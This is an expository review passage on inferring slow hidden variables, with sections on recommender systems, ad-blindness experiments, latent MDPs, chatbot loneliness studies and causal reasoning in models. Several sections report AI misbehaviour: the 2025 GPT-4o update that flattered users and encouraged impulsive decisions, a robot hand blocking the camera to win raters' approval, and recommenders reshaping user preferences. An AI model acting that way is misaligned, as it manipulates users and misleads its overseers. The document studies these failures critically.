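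They also prove the converse, that among systems with independent hidden variables, a stable distribution and additive noise, a linear match is guaranteed only if the hidden variables are Gaussian. With other distributions, the slowest output still always rises or always falls as a hidden variable increases, but along a curve.

In simulations that met the conditions, the method recovered up to 1,024 hidden variables with an R² above 0.999. It was also tested on images of a simulated two-jointed robot arm. When the joints moved at random, as the theorem assumes, the method recovered their angles with an R² of 0.95. On recordings of the arm under a trained, goal-directed controller, the overall R² never exceeded 0.5. Those recordings violated several assumptions at once, so the test can't separate their effects. Klindt and colleagues note that a goal-directed controller keeps the arm in a small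 part of its range, and they recommend training on movements closer to a random walk. The narrow range is another instance of the thermostat problem, and it also makes the hidden variables harder to recover.

Klindt and colleagues accept that observations alone can't determine whether real hidden variables are Gaussian. They argue that important variables are often sums of many small influences, and that such sums tend to be Gaussian. This may be reasonable for the buoy's current, but it is less so for a hidden switch.

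Both theorems cover cases where the data recorded at each moment contain all the information about the hidden sources, and the challenge is to undo the mixing. In the buoy example, noise obscures the current, so a single movement of the buoy contains almost no information about it, and no transformation of that movement can add more.

### When the hidden parameter belongs to a whole sequence

Sometimes a hidden variable stays constant within each sequence but differs between sequences. For instance, each speaker in a collection of recordings has a typical speaking speed, and each simulated pendulum has a fixed energy. A large collection of such sequences contains many independent values of the variable, unlike the buoy's log.

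Models can still get these variables wrong. *When does Observational Data Teach Latent Dynamics?* (2026) examines generative models, which produce new sequences resembling their training data. If 10% of the training sequences are slow, about 10% of the generated ones should be slow. Across several tasks and types of model, the study found that the generated sequences consistently departed from the training proportions, a mismatch it calls control misalignment. The affected variables include movement speed in motion planning, total energy in a simulated double pendulum, and speaking rate in the speech model Tacotron2.

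The study attributes the problem to small errors in the generated data. A sequence's hidden speed or energy has to be calculated from that data, and the calculation can turn small random errors into a consistent shift. The study tested this explanation on artificial tasks with known hidden parameters and adjustable chaos, and reproduced the effect in a toy system.

Such a shift can arise, for example, when a model generates a dot's path across a screen with a typical random error of 0.01 in each coordinate of each frame. The errors make the dot jitter, which adds to the distance it covers between frames. A dot that should move 0.01 per frame will appear to move about 0.02, while one that should move 0.1 will appear to move only about 1% too fast. The generated collection will therefore contain too few slow dots, even though the errors are equally likely in every direction.

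Standard training doesn't correct this because the loss measures error on the data, not error in the mix of hidden speeds. More sequences would help only if they reduced the jitter. A developer who knows that speed matters could compare speeds in the generated sequences with those in the training data, but someone who hasn't thought of speed would have no reason to check.

### People also learn better from slow features

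A preference for slow variables may be sensible in many natural environments, because causes often change more slowly than the sensory signals they produce. For example, a ball's colour and path stay fairly steady while the light on it flickers. *An inductive bias for slowly changing features in human reinforcement learning* (Hedrich, Schulz and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people have this preference when they learn about rewards.

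The 295 participants decided whether to accept or reject each of a series of shapes. Rejecting a shape always earned 50 coins, while accepting it earned between 0 and 100, depending on either its colour or its form. One of these features changed gradually from trial to trial and the other changed abruptly. Participants had to discover which feature determined the reward for accepting.

Participants earned more when the slow feature determined the reward. This held in two experiments with 50 people each and in a preregistered replication with 138 people after exclusions. Models fitted to the choices suggested that participants learned faster from the slow feature. The researchers found no difference in how well people applied what they had learned to new colours and forms.

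This is good evidence for a bias towards slow features, but both features were visible, so the task didn't require participants to infer a hidden slow variable. Each learning phase also lasted only 45 or 60 trials. The bias reduced participants' earnings when the fast feature was the one that mattered.

### What the successes assumed

In every successful recovery, the readings taken before the hidden variable changed much provided a lot of information about it. Two readings were enough for the noise-free logistic map, and 1,000 were usually enough for f-SFA, but a thousand movements of the buoy provide little information about its current.

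The records also covered plenty of variation. In the main f-SFA tests, the parameter followed a mixture of waves that completed 5, 11 and 13 cycles during the record. The partial exception is the test in which f-SFA learned from 29% of the parameter's range. That test relied on a nearly linear relation continuing beyond the training data.

Each method also needed an assumption about the hidden variable, such as a known equation, a fixed number of states or a Gaussian distribution. For f-SFA, the assumption is that the slowest combination of statistics is the one that matters. This can fail when the variable's effect is weak, even if the variable is slow.

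Suppose an analyst divides the buoy's million-step log into 100 windows and calculates 24 statistics for each. Only the average movement depends on the current, and it has a correlation of about 0.46 between neighbouring windows. If the other 23 statistics are independent noise, some combination of them will have a correlation of about 0.64 by chance. Slow feature analysis would therefore give a lot of weight to a meaningless combination.

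If the current were ten times stronger, the analyst could use 1,000 shorter windows. The correlation between neighbouring windows would then be about 0.9 for the average movement and about 0.2 for the best accidental combination, so the method should work. With the weaker current, the analyst would do better to ignore the other 23 statistics, but would have to know in advance to keep the average movement.

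## Slow hidden variables in decisions and human preferences

Websites and chatbots can change the slow hidden variables they depend on, such as their users' trust, habits, fatigue and tastes, whereas the analyst's predictions have no effect on the buoy's current. A single action by a website or chatbot changes these variables very little, but thousands of similar actions can have a large effect.

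Suppose a news site can fill a slot with a sober headline or with clickbait. The clickbait gets 0.1 more clicks immediately, but it also lowers the reader's trust, which reduces clicks by 0.00002 on each of the next 10,000 items. The total loss is 0.2 clicks, twice the immediate gain. If clicks per item have a standard deviation of 0.5, an experiment with 200 readers in each group would detect the immediate gain at two standard errors. Detecting the later loss would take 500,000 readers in each group, because the standard deviation of a reader's total clicks over 10,000 items is 250 times the loss.

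### Holding one action for longer

The site could instead show some readers clickbait 100 times in a row. The later loss would grow to 20 clicks per reader while the ordinary variation stayed the same, so 50 readers in each group would be enough to detect the loss. *Advantage Amplification in Slowly Evolving Latent-State Environments* (Mladenov, Meshi and colleagues, 2019) proposes this remedy for recommender systems, whose choices can affect a user over 10,000 to 100,000 later steps. An action's advantage is how much its long-run value exceeds the next best action's, and repeating the action amplifies it.

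They are mainly concerned with an error that more data can't remove. A recommender can't see a user's satisfaction, so it relies on a summary of the user's history, and the summary is imperfect. Let ε be the error that this causes in predictions of the next state, r_max the largest possible reward per step, and γ the discount factor, which makes a reward t steps away count γ^t as much as an immediate one. The error in an action's estimated value can then be as large as

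ε r_max / (1 − γ)²

With γ = 0.99 and a maximum reward of 1, an ε of 0.0001 allows an error of 1. A bad action can look better than a good one whenever the good action's advantage is less than twice this error.

The paper's test case has two kinds of content. "Chocolate" is immediately appealing but lowers satisfaction, while "kale" is less appealing but raises it. Engagement is satisfaction (from 0 to 1) multiplied by 8 for chocolate or 2 for kale. With the paper's settings, a recommender that shows only chocolate lowers satisfaction to 0.08 and averages about 0.6 engagement per recommendation. Showing only kale averages about 1.8, and alternating the two averages about 2.6.

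The researchers trained recommenders on 30,000 simulated recommendations each, with noise added to the satisfaction level. Holding each choice for three or five steps improved the results, by a factor of almost two in the best case. Part of the benefit may have come from better training data, since the recommenders also explored in blocks. The simulation was easier than a real website in one respect, because the effect of each recommendation faded over about ten steps instead of thousands.

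Holding an action for k steps has a cost, because the system can't switch when it should. If L is the most that an action's long-run value can change in one step, the loss is at most

2kL / (1 − γ)

With L = 0.001 and γ = 0.99, holding actions for five steps loses at most 1 out of a possible total of 100, and holding them for 50 loses at most 10. L tends to be smaller when the hidden variable changes more slowly, so holding actions loses less. Sudden events are more of a problem, because the system may be stuck with the wrong action when one happens. Mladenov and colleagues therefore also tried giving the recommender a fictitious penalty for each switch, which lets it switch when the benefit is large enough. This gave smaller improvements than holding actions, and penalties that were too high gave worse results than no penalty.

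### Users who learn to ignore advertisements

Google has measured a slow change of this kind in real users. People who often see poor advertisements gradually stop clicking on them, and people who see good ones click more. In an ordinary A/B test, one group of users sees the existing page (A) and another sees a new version (B), perhaps with more advertisements. The difference in clicks combines the immediate effect of the new page with any slow change in the users. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, explain that the immediate effect is usually much larger and varies with the season and with other updates to the site. They found it basically impossible to remove this variation with a statistical model.

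Instead, they changed the experiment by showing both groups the same page after months of showing them different ones. Any difference in clicks during this final period must come from what the users had seen before.

This design gives no result until the treatment ends, so the researchers added a second experiment alongside the first. Each day they drew a new random set of users from a large pool that normally saw page A, and showed them page B for that day only. They compared these users with the group that had seen page B all along. Both groups saw the same page on the same day but had different histories, so the researchers could watch the slow change as it happened.

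After each of ten changes to the number and ranking of advertisements, users' willingness to click approached a new level along a roughly exponential curve. A short test misses most of this shift. For example, if users take two months to complete 63% of it, they have completed only 21% after two weeks.

Hohnhold and colleagues report that these studies led Google to cut the number of advertisements on its mobile pages by about 50% over two years, with a positive effect on the business. This is the company's own account, and it gives no revenue figures. The design is convincing because random assignment rules out the chance correlations between slowly changing series that mislead observers. It also has a large effective sample size because it covers many separate users. But it measures only the average change in a group, so it can't show what any one user has learned.

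### Hidden variables that stay fixed for an episode

Learning how to act can be hard even with many independent cases. Suppose a clinic treats patients of several hidden types, each of which responds differently to treatment. A patient's type stays the same throughout treatment, and the clinic never learns it. The clinic wants a policy that adjusts each patient's treatment based on their responses so far.

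Kwon, Efroni and colleagues (2021), in *RL for Latent MDPs*, study this problem in general. A Markov decision process, or MDP, consists of states, actions, rewards and the probabilities of moving between states. In a latent MDP, chance selects one of M such processes at the start of each episode, and the system isn't told which. With S states and A actions, they prove that in the worst case the number of episodes needed to get within ε of the best policy is at least proportional to

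(SA/M)^M / ε²

If the clinic has 20 patient states and five drugs, SA is 100. If we ignore ε and the constant of proportionality, the bound is 2,500 episodes for two hidden types, 3.2 million for five, and 10 billion for ten.

The proof uses a problem like a combination lock. Only one sequence of M actions earns a reward, and only under one of the hidden processes. A wrong sequence gives no hint about the right one, so the system has to try an enormous number of sequences. Real patients' responses are probably more informative, since a partly correct treatment usually has some effect.

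The difficulty largely disappears if someone reveals the hidden type after each episode, for example through a test result that arrives when the treatment is over. Kwon and colleagues give an algorithm whose total shortfall over N actions, compared with the best policy it can compute, grows roughly as

H S √(M A N)

where H is the length of an episode. Going from two hidden types to ten now raises this bound by a factor of only about 2.2. The clinic still has to treat each new patient without knowing their type, but it can learn from past patients what each type needs.

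A system can also infer the type if the types differ clearly. The guarantee requires the probabilities of what happens next to differ by at least δ between any two types, for every state and action. It also requires a fairly accurate starting model and episodes whose length grows as 1/δ⁴, so halving δ makes the required length 16 times longer. In simulations with seven hidden types, the algorithm matched the version that was told the true types afterwards when its starting model was good, but settled on a worse policy when the model was poor. A reader's trust changes the probability of each click only slightly, so δ would be very small.

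### Approval of a single answer

Chatbot developers who train on users' reactions also risk missing slow effects. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of ChatGPT's models, that made it flatter users, reinforce their anger and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

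The update did well in OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small number of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. The company began withdrawing it three days later. In an earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and too little attention to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

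Neither account includes measurements, so it isn't clear how much the thumbs-up reward contributed. The flattery was easy to see, and OpenAI recognised the problem within days of release. A gradual loss of judgement or growing dependence on the chatbot would be much harder to notice. A thumbs-up records what someone thinks of one answer, and a user who is slowly becoming dependent might approve of every answer.

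OpenAI planned to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction instead. That would help with effects that users come to regret, but long-term satisfaction is harder to use as a target if the system also changes what users want. Suppose a viewer rates documentaries 6 out of 10 and quiz shows 5. After four weeks of only quiz shows, the viewer rates quiz shows 9 and documentaries 3. A recommender that maximises only the next rating shows documentaries, which earn 312 points over a year. One that maximises the year's total shows quiz shows, which earn 452. The year of quiz shows is worth only 260 by the viewer's original tastes.

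Collecting more ratings can't determine which tastes should count. People often welcome a change in their tastes, as when someone learns to enjoy opera, but the objective of maximising ratings doesn't distinguish this from manipulation. Methods that help detect slow effects also make them easier to exploit. Mladenov and colleagues describe influencing users' hidden states, including by creating new interests, as part of the main promise of reinforcement learning for recommendations.

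### Chatbots and loneliness

To look for slow effects of chatbot use, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. At the end, people who had spent more time with the chatbot each day were lonelier, socialised less and depended on it more, even after the researchers adjusted for their scores at the start.

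The participants chose how long to talk, so this doesn't prove that heavy use causes loneliness. Someone who had a bad month for other reasons might have become lonelier and talked to the chatbot more as a result. Average loneliness fell slightly over the four weeks, but everyone in the study used a chatbot, so the change could also have been seasonal.

Only the comparisons between assigned conditions were randomised, and versions of the paper report different results for them. In the March 2025 version, Fang and colleagues reported that people assigned to a voice were less lonely and less dependent than those assigned to text, with the benefits fading at high levels of use. The abstract on the MIT Media Lab's website reports no significant effects from the conditions. The March analysis also adjusted for daily use, which the conditions had affected, since people talked for longer with a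 voice than by text. Adjusting for something the treatment changes can create or hide a difference between groups, so the evidence that voice helped is weak.

Loneliness may change too slowly for a study of this length. In the March analysis, each extra point of loneliness at the start predicted an extra 0.88 of a point at the end. If people keep 88% of their difference from the average every four weeks, the correlation time is about 31 weeks. The true time is probably longer, because random errors in questionnaire answers make loneliness look less persistent than it is.

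Other randomised studies have not lasted any longer. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) assigned people to use a companion chatbot or play word games for at least ten minutes a day over three weeks. The two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness or social health. According to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), which summarises the trial, a follow-up four weeks later found that the word games had been more habit-forming than the chatbot. *Is a Random Human Peer Better Than a Highly Supportive Chatbot* (Li, Folk and colleagues, 2026) assigned 296 new university students to text a chatbot, text another student or write a short journal entry each day. After two weeks, texting the chatbot had not given the same psychological benefits as texting another student.

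A longer, observational study, *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (Folk and Dunn, 2026), followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year. Increased use of social chatbots predicted increased loneliness, measured by a single question about emotional isolation. On a broader measure of social connection, the study found evidence only of the reverse, that people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more. A year is long enough for loneliness to change, but without random assignment a slow unrecorded cause, such as worsening depression, could explain both results.

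### Good predictions from the wrong preferences

Developers often treat what people want as a hidden variable and infer it from their choices. A model that predicts those choices well may still be wrong about what people want. Steinhardt, in *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification*, illustrates this with a shop whose customers prefer cold drinks on warm days, but whose records don't include the temperature. A model is mis-specified if none of its possible settings matches the process that produced the data.

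Suppose each customer chooses between cola and tea according to the Bradley-Terry formula. On warm days, cola's score is 2.2 higher than tea's, so 90% choose cola. On cold days, tea's score is higher by the same amount, so only 10% choose cola. If half the days are warm, cola's overall share is 50%. A model with one fixed preference predicts this share perfectly by giving the two drinks equal scores, which implies that customers are indifferent between them.

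The error appears when the shop changes something. If a discount makes cola more attractive by 1 point, the model predicts that cola's share will rise to 73%. The share actually rises to 96% on warm days and 23% on cold days, for an average of 60%. Most customers already have a strong preference on any given day, so the discount changes fewer choices than the model predicts.

Steinhardt proposes judging a model by its predictions in many situations, including ones that result from interventions, instead of only in situations like those in the training data. He accepts that it's unclear how to train a model this way, since nobody observes most of those situations.

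A commenter replied that the data are at fault. Too few examples can cause the problem even when a model is well specified, and even many examples may be too alike to identify the hidden variable. The drinks example largely supports this reply. At a single price, a shop with indifferent customers and a shop whose customers have strong but changing preferences produce the same overall share. Trying several prices would distinguish the two shops, because their shares would change differently.

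Varied prices would not be enough if the model still allowed only one fixed preference, because it couldn't represent customers whose preferences change with the weather. Another commenter argued that a sufficiently capable AI would notice a poor fit and consider other kinds of model. But the AI would have no poor fit to notice if all the data came from a single price. So the shop needs both varied data and a model flexible enough to use them. If the hidden variable changes slowly, collecting the data may take years.

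### Raters who see only part of what happened

People who rate an AI system's behaviour can also mislead it if they misunderstand what it did. In one simulation, developers used ratings from people watching on video to train a robot hand to grasp a ball. The hand sometimes stopped between the camera and the ball, and the raters thought it had succeeded. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) proposes that developers model what the raters believe and apply each rating to the behaviour the rater thinks took place.

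They describe behaviour as a list of features, each with a strength. They assume that a rater multiplies the believed strength of each feature by the value they place on it, and that the rating is the sum of these products. Suppose a rater values grasping and smooth movement. In one video, the hand moves smoothly and stops in front of the ball. The rater believes both features are present and gives it 7. In another, the hand moves smoothly but clearly misses, and the rater gives it 2.

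A developer who ignores beliefs would conclude that the first movement was worth 7, and would train the robot to repeat it. One who knows what the rater believed has two equations:

grasping + smoothness = 7

smoothness = 2

Grasping is therefore worth 5, and the movement in the first video was worth only 2. If the rater had believed that the hand grasped the ball smoothly in every video, the developer would know only that the two values add up to 7. Correlated features cause the same ambiguity in ordinary comparisons, but here the features need to vary in the rater's beliefs. Lang and Forré prove that the ambiguity disappears if those beliefs linearly span all the combinations of features that can occur.

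The method depends on knowing what raters believe, which is difficult. Lang and Forré show that an approximate model can be enough if a linear formula can translate its features into the rater's and reproduce the rater's beliefs. They suggest that developers might obtain such features from the internal activity of large AI models, but their work is theoretical and they don't test this. Even a perfect model of raters' beliefs would only recover what they value. If raters value lasting trust but misjudge which answers build it, someone still has to find out how those answers affect trust over time.

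### Getting long-term feedback sooner

The simplest way to find out is to delay the rating until the consequences are known. The results on latent MDPs support this, since revealing the hidden variable after each episode was enough to avoid needing exponentially many episodes. But if a company updates its chatbot every month and waits a year for ratings, the ratings will be for a model that is 12 updates old. They will also be affected by any change the chatbot has caused in users' tastes.

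Simulated hindsight is meant to avoid the wait by having a second model predict what would happen after each answer and showing the rater this prediction before they rate the answer. This could work well for consequences that follow quickly and that the model can predict. For instance, if a chatbot recommends a camera that lacks a feature the customer asked for, a simulated purchase would reveal the mistake. The method is much less promising for the effects of a year of flattery. Short conversations contain no evidence about those effects, so a simulator trained on them would rely on its learned prior, and the rater would have no way to check its prediction.

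A third option is a surrogate, a quantity that developers can measure quickly and use to predict the long-term outcome. In *Focus on the Long-Term*, Hohnhold and colleagues (2015) built a model that predicts changes in users' willingness to click on advertisements. It uses short-term measures, including the advertisements' relevance and the quality of the pages they lead to. The model worked for a fairly wide range of changes to Google's advertising system, but the effects of changes to the page's design were much harder to predict.

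A surrogate is reliable only if new changes affect the long-term outcome in the same way as the changes used to test it. Suppose each past improvement in a chatbot's accuracy raised its thumbs-up rate by 2 points and users' trust by 1 point. A developer might conclude that trust rises half as much as the thumbs-up rate. If flattery then raises the thumbs-up rate by 4 points, the developer would expect trust to rise by 2 points, but it may fall. Training the chatbot to maximise the surrogate makes such failures more likely, as in the example of padded answers.

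Checking a surrogate also takes a long time. Each data point in Google's model came from a study that usually lasted about three months, so there were very few data points. Several studies tested similar changes, and Hohnhold and colleagues warn that cross-validation can seriously overstate a model's accuracy if similar studies are in both the training and the test data. A fairer test is to hold out every study of one kind of change and use the remaining studies to predict the held-out results.

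## Whether scale, text and intervention remove both problems

Waiting months for users' long-term reactions is expensive. Developers would need to do it less if larger models or more text could deal with hidden variables, or if a system could find out what it needed by acting. In 2022, Kirk and Krueger used a short calculation to argue against the hope that scale would be enough.

### Shorts and ice cream

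In their example, a person wearing shorts buys ice cream 90% of the time when it is sunny and 25% of the time when it isn't. The model sees the shorts but not the weather, so it can learn only an average of the two figures. Kirk and Krueger weight them by how often the sun shines:

P(ice cream | shorts) = 0.90 × P(sun) + 0.25 × P(no sun)

This gives 77% in a place where 80% of days are sunny and 38% where 20% are. A model trained on equal amounts of data from both places would learn a figure of about 58%, which is wrong for both, and more data in the same proportions wouldn't change it. Labels showing where each record came from would let the model learn a separate figure for each place.

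The exact formula uses the chance of sun given that the person is wearing shorts, not the overall chance. Suppose people wear shorts on 60% of sunny days and 5% of other days. Shorts are then good evidence of sun even in the cloudy place, and the correct figures are 89% and 74%. The gap between the two places shrinks from 39 points to 15.

Kirk and Krueger's formula does correctly predict what would happen if someone handed out shorts at random. Suppose clothes have no effect on whether people buy ice cream, so the 90% and 25% also apply to people in trousers. In the cloudy place, 38% of people would then buy ice cream whatever they were given to wear. But a model trained on ordinary records there would predict 74% for people in shorts and 31% for everyone else. A shopkeeper who took this difference as the effect of shorts would wrongly expect people to be 43 percentage points more likely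 to buy ice cream if given shorts.

### Clues to the weather

A forum reply, *OOD misgeneralisation is unlikely to be a direct x-risk from superintelligence*, objects that a deep network isn't limited to the recorded variables and could infer an unrecorded common cause of shorts, sunscreen and ice cream. ("OOD" means out-of-distribution, or unlike the training data.) Kirk and Krueger's side answered that a model can infer possible causes, but identifying the right ones requires labels or interventions.

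"Never" is too strong if the records contain enough clues. Suppose they include other purchases, such as sunscreen, that are each ten times as likely on a sunny day and otherwise unrelated to one another. The table shows the best predictions for customers in the cloudy place, by how many of these purchases they made.

| Purchases that suggest sun | Chance of ice cream, in shorts | Chance of ice cream, not in shorts |
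|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 31% |
| One | 88% | 58% |
| Two | 90% | 84% |
| Four | 90.0% | 89.9% |

With four clues, the apparent effect of shorts almost disappears. A model that learned these predictions would have good evidence that clothes don't matter, even though nobody had recorded the weather or done an experiment. It still couldn't rule out another hidden cause that left no clues.

So Kirk and Krueger's argument is weak when the context reveals the hidden variable and much stronger when it doesn't. The argument is strong for the buoy's current, since a thousand movements remove only about 9% of the uncertainty about the current.

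### Larger models and more data

Supporters of scaling expect larger models to make better use of weak evidence, because networks tend to learn strong, common correlations first and pick up weaker, rarer ones as they get larger and train on more data. A model that treats shorts as the cause of ice cream sales makes mistakes whenever someone wears shorts on a dull day. A larger model can lower its error by learning from these exceptions until the true causal structure explains the data better than any shortcut, but only if the data contain such exceptions.

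Driving is a useful test because a network can learn a shortcut even when the data contain exceptions. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, describe a network that learns to drive by copying a human driver, a method called behaviour cloning. Its camera shows a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. Braking usually continues from one moment to the next, so the light predicts the driver's next action well. The network learns to brake only when the light is on, and then fails to brake for a pedestrian. The same network drives well with the dashboard hidden.

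De Haan and colleagues also report earlier results from a realistic driving game, where one network was given the car's recent path and another was not. The network with the history predicted held-out human actions better, with an error of 0.83 compared with 0.99, so anyone choosing by held-out error would have picked it. But it drove about half as far as the other network and had nearly twice as many collisions, although the number of collisions varied a lot.

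Yue, Salia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Behavior Cloning Improves Causal Reasoning*, tested whether scale fixes this. They began with a toy version in which a network sees whether there is an obstacle, whether the brake light is on from the previous step, and three random numbers. It learns from a driver who always brakes correctly. Their measure of causal understanding is

c = log P(brake | obstacle, light off) − log P(brake | no obstacle, light on)

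A network that treats the two situations alike scores 0. One that brakes 99% of the time for the obstacle and 1% for the light scores about 4.6, using natural logarithms.

All the networks with non-linear layers learned to brake for the obstacle, and deeper ones learned faster. A linear network made no progress, even though a linear rule could solve the task. The data made this learning possible because the light stays off for a moment after each obstacle appears and stays on for a moment after it disappears. Those moments distinguish the right rule from the shortcut. If the light had matched the obstacle at every step, the data would have been on a line, and extra layers could not have provided the missing evidence.

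Yue and colleagues trained networks with between 150 million and 1.2 billion parameters to play 3D video games from recordings of human players. The largest training set had about 500 million frames, or 7,000 hours. For the largest network, each doubling of the data removed about 15% of the error that more data could eliminate, so halving that error took about 19 times as much data.

These networks received their own past actions as well as the picture, so they could repeat what they had just done instead of using the picture. A causality score measured how much they relied on the picture. Some frames were replaced with frames from other scenes in the same game, while the past actions were left unchanged. The more this changed a network's predictions, the higher its score. Scores generally rose with network size and the amount of data, except with the smallest training set, which had about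 30 million frames.

This is good evidence that scale makes networks copy their past actions less. It is weaker evidence of causal understanding, because the score doesn't show whether a network uses the right part of the picture. A network that braked whenever it saw a brake light would also change its predictions when the picture changed. Scores also kept rising after the networks began to overfit and their predictions on new data were getting worse.

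### Language models facing hidden causes

*CausalGame* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 language models on problems designed to make simple correlations misleading. The model designs a drone by deciding how much protection to give each of seven parts, so that as many drones as possible survive a mission. It can try out designs on 200 drones in up to ten batches before submitting a final design for testing on 1,000 drones.

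In one group of scenarios, a working antenna gives off signals that help the enemy find the drone. Bad weather sometimes destroys the antenna, and drones that lose it are more likely to survive. The model can inspect only the survivors, many of which have damaged antennas. Protecting the antenna would make drones easier to find, even though the damage seems to call for it. In another group, hidden electromagnetic interference affects both a drone's altitude and its chance of failure, so altitude seems to affect failure more than it does.

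The best model averaged 68.0% survival, compared with 52.0% for random designs and 78–85% for the best possible designs, depending on the scenario. The models also wrote reports explaining their designs, which other language models graded. Only 5–7% of sessions received any credit for causal reasoning. The graders agreed only moderately on this part, so the exact percentage is uncertain, but they gave no credit in the great majority of cases. Even successful designs often came with poor explanations.

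Using more computation to answer didn't clearly help. GPT-5.5 averaged 66.8% at its standard setting, 67.8% at a higher reasoning setting and 65.4% at the highest. CausalGame scores were only weakly related to scores on other benchmarks, with rank correlations below 0.35 for all but one, so progress on those benchmarks may not carry over to this task. However, the study didn't vary model size while keeping everything else fixed, so it can't rule out an effect of scale. It covers models up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and newer ones may do better.

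When the researchers gave the models balanced records instead of records biased towards survivors, average survival rose from 63.8% to 72.5%. This helped the models more than extra reasoning did.

### Learning causes from text

Kirk and Krueger's example leaves out reading, one of the main ways people learn about causes. A commenter on their post pointed out that training text contains many causal facts, such as that the moon causes tides and that tiny organisms cause mould. The commenter had also learned science from books and papers instead of experiments. Text also includes general lessons, such as that correlation isn't causation. A model that has learned all this might make reasonable guesses about the effects of its own actions, and could then improve those guesses by acting.

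Text contains reports of experiments, including randomised trials, so it isn't purely observational data in the way a thermostat log is. A model trained on a trial report can learn what happened after researchers changed a drug's dose, even though the model itself changed nothing.

Krueger agreed that models would learn to imitate human discussions of causes, but doubted that they would reason about causes robustly. A model that solves one set of problems well may still fail on problems of a different kind. The commenter replied that GPT-3, a 2020 language model, already solved maths problems it hadn't been specially trained on. Krueger was more optimistic about models that use outside tools, but no more optimistic that their internal reasoning would be sound.

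An early version of CausalGame accidentally revealed the scenario's name, which could hint at the trap. In trials where a model repeated the name in its report, access to it raised survival by an average of 18.5 points. This probably overstates the benefit of understanding the trap, because the software also exposed other information and one model's survival rate reached 94%, above the stated optimum. Even so, models that had failed to discover a mechanism from data could often use a description of it.

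Using a description correctly can still be difficult. Astorga, Kriz and van der Schaar (2026) note in *CauSim* that language models have trouble with causal questions even when they know all the mechanisms. For example, a model may know how a drug affects a protein and how the protein affects a tumour, but misjudge how large an untreated patient's tumour would have been with the drug. Real data can't supply the correct answer for training, because nobody can observe the same patient both with and without the drug.

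Astorga and colleagues had language models write computer programs that simulate small worlds, so that running a program gives the right answer to any such question. They trained models on questions about these worlds, with made-up variable names so that the models couldn't rely on medical or other knowledge. The trained models improved on medical questions they hadn't seen and on other researchers' tests, and did better than larger models from the same family without this training.

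This makes text more useful as a source of causal knowledge, because a model has to combine facts from different places. But the questions came with a complete description of each simulated world, so the experiments didn't test whether a model could discover a hidden variable.

Even a model that used text perfectly would lack information about the patient with failing kidneys. In the earlier formula for the drug's effect, (b + c s) u, it could get b and c from medical literature, but it would need the patient's chart or a blood test to get s, the state of this patient's kidneys. Similarly, it could learn from a physics textbook how walls store heat, but not how much heat the walls of this particular house store.

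### Using human judgement as the prior

A more deliberate way to use human knowledge is to replace the network's assumptions with a person's. In *Learning the prior*, Paul Christiano (2020) considers a network trained on one set of questions, D, and used on a different set, D*. Its answers on D* depend on a "somewhat strange prior", such as a preference for small weights or for whatever solution training finds most easily. Such preferences are not close to what a person would believe after studying the same data.

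Instead, a person could study D and use what they learn to answer a random sample of questions from D*. A network would train on those answers and then answer the rest of D*. The person's reasoning would cover the shift from D to D*. Because the network's training sample comes from D*, it would only have to generalise between questions of the same kind.

If D is too large for one person, the system searches for a set of written lessons, z, that a person finds plausible and that helps the person predict the outcomes in D. In symbols, it looks for the z with the highest value of

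log P(z) + Σ log P(y | x, z)

where P(z) is how plausible the person finds the lessons, and P(y | x, z) is the probability the person would give to outcome y for question x if the lessons were true. The sum covers all the examples in D.

For the thermostat house, z might include the heat-balance formula, which fits the log and is plausible to anyone who knows some physics. But if z also included how much heat the walls store, nobody could check that amount against the log. Replacing the network's prior with a person's helps only if the person's guess is better, and a person may have no useful guess about a slow variable that nobody has thought of.

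Christiano later expressed doubts about the plan in the comments. To compete with an ordinary network, z might have to hold about as much information as the network's weights, in a form people can read. He called this really hard and perhaps just a restatement of the original problem. He also acknowledged that the method guarantees only good average performance on D*, so a network could still fail disastrously on rare questions.

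### Learning by intervening

An experiment can answer the question about shorts without any prior knowledge of the weather. Suppose the shopkeeper in the cloudy place randomly gives shorts to 20 people and trousers to another 20. About 38% of each group will buy ice cream. The standard error of the difference is about 15 points, so even this small experiment would be strong evidence against a 43-point effect. Random assignment works because the weather can't influence who gets the shorts.

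De Haan and colleagues used interventions to correct causal confusion in imitation learning. They proved that, under mild assumptions, a network can correctly predict what an expert would do after interventions only if it has learned which variables influence the expert. There are 2ⁿ possible sets of influences for n variables, or about a billion for the 30 variables they used to describe the video game Pong.

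They didn't train a billion networks. They trained one network with random sets of variables hidden from it, so that it learned a policy for each set. They then used one of two methods to find the right set:

- In the expert-query method, they looked for situations where the policies disagreed most and asked the expert what to do. If some policies brake for the light and others for the pedestrian, the most useful question shows the light without a pedestrian, or the reverse.
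- In the policy-execution method, they ran different policies, recorded the total reward for each run, and estimated how much each variable helped or hurt.

Both methods, running policies and asking the expert, were tested on two simple control tasks and three Atari games, with the expert's previous action added to the inputs as a misleading clue. On the control tasks, running policies identified the right variables within tens of attempts. Asking the expert also worked, and took far fewer questions than a standard method that asks about every situation the network encounters. On the Atari games, running policies improved performance on all three, but asking the expert didn't help. Both methods worked less well when the inputs mixed several variables together, as real camera images do.

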